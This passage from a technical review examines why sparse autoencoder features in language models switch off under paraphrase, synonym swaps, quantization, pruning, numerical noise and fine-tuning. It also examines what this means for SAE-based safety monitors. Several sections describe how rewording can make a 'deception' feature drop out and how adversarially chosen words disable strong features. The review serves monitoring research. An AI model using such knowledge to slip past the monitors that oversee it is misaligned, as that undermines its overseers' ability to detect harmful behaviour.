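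Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity in all seven types of SAE tested. One known cause is absorption, where a general feature stays off because a more specific one covers the case. For instance, a "math" feature may be inactive on a text about algebra if the dictionary also has an "algebra" feature. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

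### Rare features and the number of active places

Huang and colleagues used real paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* and got the opposite result for the number of active features. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o rewrite 150 texts twice each, telling it to keep the meaning but change the words and sentence structure. They checked the pairs by hand, kept 295, and used 148 of those as the main test set.

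Rare features here are those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, medium features on 5% to 50%, and common features on at least half. Going from 3,072 features with $k = 32$ to 12,288 features with $k = 128$ lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.650 to 0.585 and that of common features from 0.998 to 0.956.

That comparison changes the width and $k$ together, so Huang and colleagues also trained three SAEs for each combination of three widths and three values of $k$. The table gives averages over the widths. In a near tie, the $k$-th highest score and the next highest are less than 0.01 apart.

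| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare features | Examples with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features. The reconstruction error of the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ grew. A designer who chose $k$ for the best reconstruction would therefore get the least stable rare features.

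The most likely reason Tian and colleagues found the reverse is that the two studies count different cases. Tian and colleagues start mostly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues count every rare feature that is active on the original text, however weakly. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 adds 96 lower-ranked places to the count and moves the cutoff further from the features that were already active. Average stability can therefore fall even if no strong feature becomes less stable. If this is right, a larger $k$ does little harm to a monitor that only uses strong activations, but it adds many unstable features to an audit's active sets.

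Several details of the set-up limit how far the numbers carry over to a real monitor:

- The SAEs learned to reconstruct single tokens, but the test used the average activation vector over a whole text of up to 64 tokens. A monitor that reads each token would never see such a vector.
- In a typical SAE with $k = 128$, 11,892 features were active at least once, and 8,758 of these were active on less than 0.5% of vectors. The sensitivity averages leave them out because there was too little data on each.
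- The absolute level is unsettled. The same configuration scored 0.585 on the main test set, 0.467 on a larger set of 1,712 pairs, and 0.454 in an appendix comparison. Differences within one test set are more informative than the levels.

Sensitivity was also lower in SAEs trained on more data. In the widest SAEs with $k = 128$, sensitivity for rare features was 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens, 0.748 after a million, and 0.585 after ten million.

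### Drop rates by distance from the cutoff

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to small margins. They sorted the features selected on the original texts into eight equal groups by margin and counted how many in each group were missing from the paraphrase's active set.

| Group, by margin | Average rank on the original | Average rank on the paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the cutoff | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
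| 2 | 104 | 133 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 4 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 5 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 6 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 7 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| Farthest from the cutoff | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

The margin also predicts reasonably well which individual features drop out. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. It was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers.

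However, rank alone doesn't explain the fourth group. Its features fell to an average rank of 99, still inside the top 128, yet two thirds of them dropped out. The reason must be the ReLU that these SAEs apply after choosing the top 128, which acts as a second cutoff. A feature in the top 128 is still off if its score is zero or negative, and with $k = 128$, the last places often go to features with negative scores.

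This probably inflates the highest drop rates too. The table covers 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 places for each of the 295 pairs, so it seems to include places whose scores were already zero or negative on the original text. Those features were never active, so they could not have dropped out. The trend is still convincing, but 94.1% is best read as an upper limit.

A check on a public JumpReLU SAE (layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B, about 16,000 features) avoids this problem because only features above their thresholds count as selected. When the text was paraphrased, about 24% of the 9,174 active cases dropped out. The rate was 61.8% in the group nearest the threshold and 1.5% in the group farthest from it.

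The 61.8% is higher than the Gaussian noise of the previous section could produce, because that noise flips even a feature exactly at its threshold only half the time. Paraphrasing lowered the activations of borderline features on average. In the nearest group, the mean margin went from 0.096 above the threshold to 0.338 below it. This is consistent with regression to the mean. A feature that barely passes its threshold often does so because the particular wording happened to activate it more strongly, and other wordings with the same meaning will usually activate it less.

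Huang and colleagues repeated the sensitivity measurements with TopK SAEs on two larger models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.987 to 0.929 as the width increased from 6,144 to 24,576 and $k$ from 32 to 128. On Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.672 to 0.647 as the width increased from 16,384 to 65,536 with $k$ fixed at 64.

Near ties at the cutoff can't fully explain why features drop out. The larger Qwen SAE had near ties on 74% of examples and lost few rare features, while the larger Gemma SAE had them on only 19% and lost over a third. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the scores, because a gap of 0.01 may be large in one SAE and small in another. But the Gemma features' scores must also change more when the text is reworded, or the features must respond to wording that the paraphrase removed.

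### Pairwise rank stabilization

If features drop out because competitors overtake them, training could penalise exactly that. Huang and colleagues call their method pairwise rank stabilization. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction loss on single-token activations.
2. Take an original text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$, average the activations of each over its tokens, and compute the encoder scores. Let $S$ be the set of features active on the original.
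3. Find the $R$ features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, at ranks $k+1$ to $k+R$. These are the competitors.
4. Combine the competitors' scores into one number $B$, a kind of average that gives more weight to the higher scores:

$$B = \tau\Big(\log \sum_{j=k+1}^{k+R} e^{u_{(j)}(x')/\tau} - \log R\Big)$$

5. Add a penalty for every feature in $S$ whose score on the paraphrase isn't at least $\gamma$ above $B$:

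$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{i\in S}\Big[\gamma - \big(u_i(x') - B\big)\Big]_+$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. In the main experiment, $R$ was 8, $\tau$ was 1, $\gamma$ was 0.01 and $\lambda$ was 0.004. Suppose there are only two competitors, with scores of 4.8 and 4.6, so that $B$ is about 4.71. A feature that was active on the original and scores 4.5 on the paraphrase adds $0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22$ to the average before the multiplication by $\lambda$. A feature that scores 5 or even 50 adds nothing, so the penalty raises features only to around the cutoff.

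On the main test set, the method raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.707. Because Huang and colleagues had used that set to choose the method and its settings, they also ran the same SAEs on 856 new texts with two paraphrases each. Sensitivity rose less on these texts, from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.888.

Simpler repairs did worse than rank stabilization. Penalizing any difference between the two active sets raised sensitivity only to 0.655. Forcing a wider gap between the $k$-th and the next score reduced near ties from 54% to 27% of examples, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and sensitivity fell to 0.428. Rank stabilization did not change the share of near ties, but it changed which features end up above the cutoff.

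As a control, Huang and colleagues also measured how often a rare feature that was active on one text was active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. The repair raised the rate from 69.0% to 75.5% for the true paraphrase and from 45.2% to 50.7% for the unrelated text. So 5.5 points of the 6.5-point gain also appeared when the texts shared no meaning. In a separate audit, they report that few rare features became common and false positives on unrelated text stayed low. Even so, most of the gain in this control seems to come from features being active more often in general. In a monitor, that would mean fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

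The repair also transferred poorly to larger SAEs. On the larger Qwen SAE, sensitivity was already high and rose only from 0.929 to 0.946. On the larger Gemma SAE, it fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639. Huang and colleagues suggest that too few features lie near Gemma's cutoff for the method to have much effect. This is plausible, but if so, the method does not address whatever is removing a third of Gemma's rare features.

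### One synonym

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller change than a full paraphrase. They used GPT-4.1-mini to produce 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym. They then added a short prompt to the text ("The previous sentence is about") and compared the most active features at the prompt's last token before and after the replacement. They used public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and public TopK SAEs for Llama 3 8B.

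Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features. The share that remained among the most active ranged from 73.4% on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,000 features, to 66.2% on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000. If 100 features are active, about 30 drop out and 30 others replace them. The two versions of the text then share 70 of 130 features, which gives 0.54 on the overlap measure that audits use. An auditor could easily mistake this for a real change in the model's state. However, the texts were only 5 to 30 tokens long, so one word made up a large part of some of them.

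The same experiment also tracked a few individual features per text, and the synonyms flipped none of them in any of the five SAEs. The 30% turnover happens among weaker features that Li and colleagues did not track individually. They picked the five features with the highest values on the text to test whether features switch off, and five with the lowest to test whether features switch on. Some of the lowest may be dead features that no text can activate. Both choices avoid features near the cutoff. In the paraphrase experiments, the features farthest above the cutoff dropped out only 0.6% of the time under TopK and 1.5% under JumpReLU, so one would expect no flips among the top five.

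Together, the results support a monitor that triggers only when a feature is among the strongest on a text, at least when the rewording isn't meant to disrupt the features. They don't offer the same support for monitoring a safety feature that is usually active at a moderate level. Li and colleagues also found that words chosen to disrupt the features could switch off even strong ones, while the model's own activations still carried the text's main concept.

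### Adding an adjective

Some small edits add to a text's meaning, and one would then expect new features to appear while the old ones remain. As Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) write in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, "A shovel should not become less of a shovel because it is yellow". They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun in a fixed sentence and adding up to five adjectives one at a time. At each step, they compared the features active on the noun with those active on the same noun without adjectives.

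Adding adjectives typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's features. The losses grew with the number of adjectives, although the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. They also grew with layer depth and levelled off at around 50% in the later layers, even with a single adjective. The pattern held in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

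A TopK SAE that always uses its full number of active features can't pass this test, because the features for "yellow" have to replace others. But most of the SAEs in the study don't fix the number of active features. SAEs can also pass in principle. When Bolik and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on artificial data made from known concepts, combining two concepts mostly gave the union of their features, as long as the SAE was wide enough.

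Bolik and colleagues looked at the encoder scores of the lost features, where threshold artifacts would show up. In Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier in the model's computation. Of these, around 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. They conclude that the adjective weakened these features more than it suppressed them.

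For JumpReLU, "near zero" covers every score from minus the threshold to plus the threshold, so being near zero doesn't show that the dropped features were near misses. A feature with a threshold of 5 counts as near zero at a score of 4.95 and also at 0. At 4.95 the change would be a threshold artifact, but at 0 the feature's direction would really have disappeared from the model's state.

The definition may also explain two apparent exceptions. In Mistral 7B, almost all the lost features that had been active earlier had negative scores. But Mistral's SAEs use a plain ReLU, so an inactive feature can't have a positive score, and "near zero" covers only the range from −0.1 to 0. In GPT-2 Small, neither category covered many of the lost features. Its SAEs use TopK, where a feature with a clearly positive score can still be inactive because other features score higher. Counting features by their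 distance from the actual cutoff would settle the question for all the models.

Bolik and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is interference, in which feature directions overlap, so adding some can lower the scores of others. Adding random combinations of dictionary directions to the activations reproduced losses of a similar size in some layers, but not the increase with depth. The other is absorption, in which a more specific feature such as "yellow shovel" activates instead of "shovel". But the Gemma 3 SAEs, which were trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, lost features at similar rates to the other SAEs.

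A simpler explanation is that some of the lost features reflect a real change in the model's representation of the noun. By the time the model reaches the noun, its attention heads have brought in information about the adjective, and it is useful for a language model to represent "shovel" differently when the shovel is yellow. The study can't show how many of the losses may have this cause, so its loss rates don't carry over directly to paraphrases.

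### When a dropout is correct

A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature encodes a particular phrase, a formal tone or a type of sentence, it should switch off when the paraphrase removes it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether the features that dropped out stood for concepts a person would recognise. Their sensitivity scores therefore mix threshold artifacts with features that were right to switch off.

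Feature labels make it hard to notice that a feature depends on particular wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that researchers often find reasoning features by comparing texts with and without reasoning. Texts with reasoning contain more words like "therefore" or "wait", so a feature that responds only to those words separates the two groups very well. It will be labeled "reasoning", but it will stop responding when someone reasons in other words.

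Two controls can distinguish the cases. One removes the telltale words but keeps the reasoning, and the other does the reverse. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies both to SAEs that process single tokens and to SAEs that process longer chunks of text. For backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of thought for another, a chunk-level feature still detected 66% of passages after the telltale words were removed, compared with under 5% for both token-level methods. Most monitors use token-level features, so a large share of dropouts may be unrelated to the cutoff.

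Sometimes a text is reworded specifically to make a feature drop out. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to detect AI-written text, a task that depends on style. It tests whether a feature drives the detector's verdict by having a language model rewrite the text to remove that feature. It then measures how far the feature's activation falls and how much all the other active features change. The second measurement would be just as useful in a sensitivity test, because it shows how much any rewrite changes the features.

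When a "deception" feature drops out because its encoder score fell just below the cutoff, the dropout is a threshold artifact, and a lower cutoff would recover the feature. A correct dropout can be worse for someone who relies on the monitor. It happens when the feature only ever tracked words that deceptive texts tend to contain, so its score collapses when those words change and no cutoff can make it detect the reworded deception.

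### Meaningful changes that barely register

Features can also fail in the opposite way, by staying almost the same when they should change. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of a medical record that says a patient received 3 doses, compared with one that says 8. To measure how strongly an SAE responds to such a change, Balogh takes the distance between the two lists of feature values and divides it by the length of the original list:

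$$D = \frac{\|\mathbf{f}(x') - \mathbf{f}(x)\|}{\|\mathbf{f}(x)\|}$$

Swapping a number gave an average response of 0.073 on Gemma 2 2B, using a ReLU SAE with 4,096 features read at the last token. The average was 0.035 in the least responsive fifth of the examples. JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same models responded almost as weakly, so a sharper cutoff doesn't fix the weak responses.

Features can retain information even when their response is small. In Balogh's tests, a simple classifier could still read the dose from the feature values almost perfectly, because the digit is in the text. Negation was a clearer failure, since the SAE lost part of a distinction that was present in the model's activations. On Qwen 2.5 3B, a classifier could tell negated sentences from their counterparts with an AUROC of 1.00 using the activations, but only 0.85 using the SAE's features.

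Balogh's repair adds a penalty for responding unevenly to a family of similar edits, such as number swaps. The penalty is the Gini coefficient of the responses, which is zero when the SAE responds equally to every edit in the family. On Gemma 2, the repair roughly doubled the response in the weakest fifth of number swaps, to 0.074. For negation on Qwen, it raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.91. But the repaired SAEs were slightly worse at representing the dose. In real chest X-ray reports, they brought no reliable gain on negation, and on Gemma 2 they were worse at telling left from right.

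This repair conflicts with rank stabilization. Huang and colleagues train features to ignore changes in wording, while Balogh's edit families include synonyms and typos alongside negations and numbers. On Gemma 2, the average response to typos more than tripled. An SAE that responds more to every edit will also lose more features under harmless rewording, unless its response to changes in meaning grows faster. Balogh tested this by measuring how well the distance between feature lists separated meaningful edits from harmless ones. The AUROC rose by 0.037 on Gemma 2 and 0.048 on Qwen 2.5, but did not clearly change on GPT-2.

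## Features that change when the model is rounded, compressed or retrained

A feature can also flip when the text stays the same but the model changes. After testing a model, developers often store it with fewer bits, remove some of its weights, train it further or move it to other hardware. The SAE usually stays the same, so it receives activations slightly different from those it was trained on.

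### From a rounded weight to a flipped feature

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight to the closest point on an evenly spaced grid. With 6 bits, the grid has at most 64 points. If the largest weight in a group is 0.31, the points are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12. Removing a bit roughly doubles the spacing.

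Each unit in the model multiplies many inputs by rounded weights and adds the results, so its output is slightly wrong. The next layer takes this output as input and adds its own rounding errors. These errors slightly shift the activation vector that the SAE receives. The shift changes the encoder scores and can turn a feature near its threshold on or off, just as a change of wording can.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how rounding a model affects its SAE features. Duan ran the same text through the 16-bit and rounded versions of two models and, for each model, used the same SAE to read both versions. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B uses JumpReLU, and the one for Pythia-70M uses plain ReLU. For each feature, Duan computed the token-by-token correlation between its values in the two versions. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation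 was above 0.9, "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Gemma 2 2B: change in perplexity | Gemma 2 2B: features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
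| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the table, Duan cut the text into separate blocks, which left the model with little context at the start of each. With longer, overlapping windows, the 6-bit Gemma model's perplexity was 3.5% lower than the original's. Rounding had slightly improved the model by this standard test, yet only 51.3% of its active features survived.

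The improvement may be a quirk of the set-up. Even with overlapping windows, the original model's perplexity was 46, which is high for a model of this size. Something in the set-up may have worsened the model's performance in a way that rounding happened to offset.

The 51.3% survival rate also depends heavily on the cutoff Duan chose. The median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so the typical feature was almost exactly at the cutoff. On Pythia, lowering the cutoff to 0.8 raised the survival rate from 62% to 80%. About half of Gemma's active features had degraded at 6 bits, but none had a correlation below 0.5, so they had not disappeared.

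Like the sensitivity scores in the previous section, the percentages leave out the rarest features. They cover only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens. For Gemma, that was 7,144 of 16,384 features.

### How much of the loss comes from the threshold

Duan's study can't distinguish threshold crossings from changes in the underlying scores, because it compares feature values only after applying the selection rule. A correlation of 0.8 could mean the scores barely moved but often crossed the threshold, or that the scores themselves changed a lot.

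By a rough calculation, flips alone could account for the losses on Gemma. If a rare feature has about the same value wherever it is active, and rounding switches it off on 10% of those tokens and on at an equal number of new ones, its correlation with its original values falls to about 0.9. Without flips, random errors in the active values would have to be about 48% of the typical value to lower the correlation as much. Errors that large would push many JumpReLU scores below their thresholds, so flips almost certainly contributed to the losses.

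The Pythia results suggest that threshold flips weren't the whole cause. Because ReLU has no jump at its threshold, flips caused by tiny score changes would hardly affect the correlation. Yet over a third of Pythia's features failed to survive at 6 bits, so their scores must have changed appreciably relative to their usual values. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require recording the encoder scores in both versions of the model before the selection rule is applied.

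The errors also seem to build up through the model. On Pythia at 6 bits, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2 and 62.4% at layer 4, although the two layers have different SAEs.

The best single predictor of a feature's survival was its peak value in the original model. Among the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peaks, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. This fits both explanations, since a weak feature is never far above its threshold and a given error is a larger share of its value. A developer can therefore tell which features are most at risk before rounding a model. Duan predicted survival on Gemma with an AUROC of 0.97 using four simple statistics from the original model.

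### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Duan pruned roughly the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity by 6.1%, a little more than rounding to 6 bits did. Only 38.6% of the features survived. Pruning and rounding mostly harmed the same features, and their rankings of features by damage had a correlation of 0.98. A feature therefore seems to be at risk mainly because it is weak, however the weights are changed.

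Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google's public SAEs to pruned models. On the intact Gemma 3 1B, an average of 11.4 features were active per token. Removing the smallest half of the weights reduced this to 4.5. They also removed half the weights using Wanda, a method that takes into account how large a weight's inputs usually are. In that case 11.0 features were still active, and the SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. They conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda.

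But the pruned model could hardly predict text. Its perplexity was 34,020, compared with 64 for the intact model. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well and find a normal number of active features in a model that no longer works.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) also reports that the original SAEs worked on Wanda-pruned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with only a slight loss of quality. These results are averages, so they don't show whether a particular feature is still active on the same tokens.

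Borobia and colleagues also report that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. When they removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights by size, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Unlike Duan, they trained a new TopK SAE on the pruned model and counted a feature as surviving if the new SAE had one with a matching direction. By the same measure, SAEs trained on one model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. The SAEs for the intact and pruned models appear to have had the same starting point, so rare features may match simply because training rarely adjusts them. Duan avoided this problem by using a fixed SAE, and common features failed more often in that test too. So among features active on at least 0.1% of tokens, the rarer ones don't seem especially fragile.

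### Noise from batch size and hardware

A model can produce slightly different activations for the same input even if its weights don't change. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In a language model, the order depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, the number of requests processed together, which changes with a provider's traffic.

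*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that in bf16, changing only the batch size moved activations by a median of 0.5% of their length in a Gemma model and up to 1.3% in models with 8 billion parameters. The shift was about eight times smaller in fp16, which keeps three more binary digits of each number. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same factor of eight for a model's output scores, and no changed output tokens in 32,640 steps with the 32-bit format fp32. Software can matter more than batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that major updates to the libraries that run the calculations moved activations by 1 to 5%.

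None of these studies counted feature flips, and there seems to be no published count, but the flip condition allows a rough estimate. Suppose $k$ features are active with similar values, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If the activation vector has length $L$, each value is about $L/\sqrt{k}$. Noise of length $\rho L$ in a random direction among $d$ dimensions changes a score by about $\rho L/\sqrt{d}$, assuming encoder rows of length 1. As a share of a typical active score, the change is

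$$\rho\,\sqrt{k/d}$$

For a model with 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and $\rho = 0.013$, this is 0.2%. If scores near the threshold are spaced similarly to those Karne measured on Gemma-3-27B, an active feature would switch off on about 0.16% of the tokens on which it is active, or once in every 600. With 100 active features per token, one would drop out on about every sixth token. A library update that moved activations by 5% would cause roughly four times as many dropouts.

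The estimate combines figures from different models and could be several times too high or too low. It also assumes that the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. Noise along a feature's encoder row would flip the feature far more often. Features in TopK SAEs probably also flip more often, since *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found near ties at the cutoffs of these SAEs.

The closest thing to a direct count comes from mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each of many layers uses a TopK rule to send each token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B when identical text was run through two programs, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94%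 of tokens had a different choice in at least one layer. Features in an SAE used as a monitor should flip less often, because a flipped feature has no effect on the model, while a changed routing choice disturbs the layers after it.

If the estimate is about right, batch noise is a minor problem for most audits. Two active sets of 100 features would have an overlap of about 0.997, compared with 0.54 after the one-word synonym changes described earlier. Batch noise could still change the result in a borderline case, and an auditor who reran the text might not reproduce the change.

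This noise is also largely avoidable. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results by fixing the chip type, software and batch size, except with a few routines for quantized models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes routines that give identical results on three types of chip and at every batch size tested up to 64.

### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

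Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, changes activations much more than numerical noise does. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked about as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model and on the few tokens with unusually large activations. For image models, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original dictionary "effectively collapses" after ordinary fine-tuning.

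A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a retrained model's activations almost as well as the original's while different features are active. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 100 active features on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Reconstruction was only 7 to 9% worse on the chat versions. But on the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, the overlap between active sets was 0.1 to 0.5, so the versions shared between 18 and 67 of their 100 active features. Because the study selected tokens with large changes, most of these flips are unlikely to be threshold artifacts.

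One experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, showed that the change was real. Of the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, only 5 were also among the top 64 in the base model. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut its safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to 10%. Training had given existing features a role in refusing requests, which labels written for the base model might not mention.

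In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and used the original JumpReLU SAEs to compare the versions. After training on a reasoning task, activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals (1 means the same direction), but the similarity of the feature values was only 0.56. At first glance, the SAE seems to exaggerate a small change.

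Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. The estimate above suggests that a change of this size in a random direction would switch off only about 6% of the active features, far too few to bring the similarity down to 0.56. So either fine-tuning moved the activations along directions that the features respond to, or the vectors share a large constant part that hides how much the rest changed. Either would mean that many scores really changed.

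Chopra also measured flips by shifting the original activations along the main directions of change. The published totals, between 10 and 50 flipped features per layer, match a count of the ten most affected features for each direction, so they can't serve as a flip rate. Chopra's conclusion that safety training mainly disrupts early layers relies on these totals, so the evidence for it is weak.

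### Running a monitor on a different version

Suppose a developer validates a monitor with 20 features on a 16-bit model and then runs the 6-bit version. If the features behave like typical Gemma features in Duan's study, about ten of them will no longer follow their original values closely, and the usual performance tests may not detect the change. At 8 bits, probably none would be affected. Features with high peak values are the safest choice, and developers who use better rounding methods than round-to-nearest may lose fewer features.

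A feature that survives by Duan's definition can still cause missed alarms, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If rounding lowers all of a feature's values by 20%, the correlation is still 1, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold will miss some cases it used to catch.

The developer may not know that the model has changed, for example if another company runs it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compresses activations into short fingerprints and compares them with those of a trusted copy. With only two output tokens, this method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). The fingerprint can show that the model is different, but the developer still has to repeat the validation on that version to find out whether the monitor works.

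## What happens when one feature is switched off on purpose

Rewording, rounding and retraining switch features on or off as a side effect, but researchers also switch them off deliberately to test whether they help cause a behaviour. A feature may be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. In an ablation, researchers set one feature's value to zero, run the rest of the model and compare the result with an ordinary run. Most causal claims about features depend on this experiment.

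The usual procedure is to encode the activation vector, zero the feature, decode, and pass the result to the next layer. The decoded vector would differ from the original even without the edit, because an SAE never reconstructs its input exactly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses a baseline run that encodes and decodes without changing any feature. An alternative is to subtract only the feature's contribution from the original vector. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, and this keeps everything the SAE failed to capture.

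After switching off a feature, researchers can check the model's output, for example whether it still refuses a request, or check which features change in a later layer. Unlike the output, the later features depend on a second dictionary with its own cutoff, so switching off the first feature can turn them on or off, just as rewording the prompt can.

### What an attribution graph predicts

Running the model again shows exactly what one ablation does, but a short prompt can have thousands of active features. An attribution graph estimates all their effects at once from derivatives. For SAEs on two neighbouring layers, let $J$ be the Jacobian of the model's computation between them, a table of how fast each coordinate of the later activation vector changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. The link from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is

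$$W_{ji} = \mathbf{e}_j\cdot(J\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the later feature's encoder row. The product $J\mathbf{d}_i$ is the effect of one unit of feature $i$ on the later activation vector, and the dot product is the part of that effect that reaches feature $j$'s encoder score. Zeroing feature $i$ should therefore change the later score $u_j$ by about $-f_i W_{ji}$.

The larger problem arises in the step from scores to values, because the graph keeps the active set from before the ablation. It adds the predicted changes to the values of features that were already active and leaves all the others at zero. The prediction therefore omits features that the ablation turns on, and it shows features that the ablation turns off as having changed only a little.

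Suppose the later SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features per token, and the top three scores are 6.0, 3.1 and 3.0. An ablation changes these scores by −0.5, −0.2 and +0.1, to 5.5, 2.9 and 3.1. The third feature now replaces the second, so the true changes in value are −0.5, −3.1 and +3.1. The graph predicts −0.5, −0.2 and 0. Dividing the length of the prediction's error by the length of the true change gives a relative error of 0.96. Predicting no change would give 1, so the graph is hardly better, even though its derivatives were exactly right.

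### How often the active set changes

Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. The SAEs have 32,768 features and keep 16 per token on Pythia-70M and 32 on Pythia-160M. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li zeroed each active feature in turn and recorded the features at the next layer, for a total of 8,192 ablations for each Pythia-70M pair and 16,384 for the Pythia-160M pair. Li did the same for one pair of ReLU SAEs.

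| SAE pair | Ablations that changed the next active set | Share of squared value change on flipped features | Error of the attribution graph | Error of the margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
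| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU: Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

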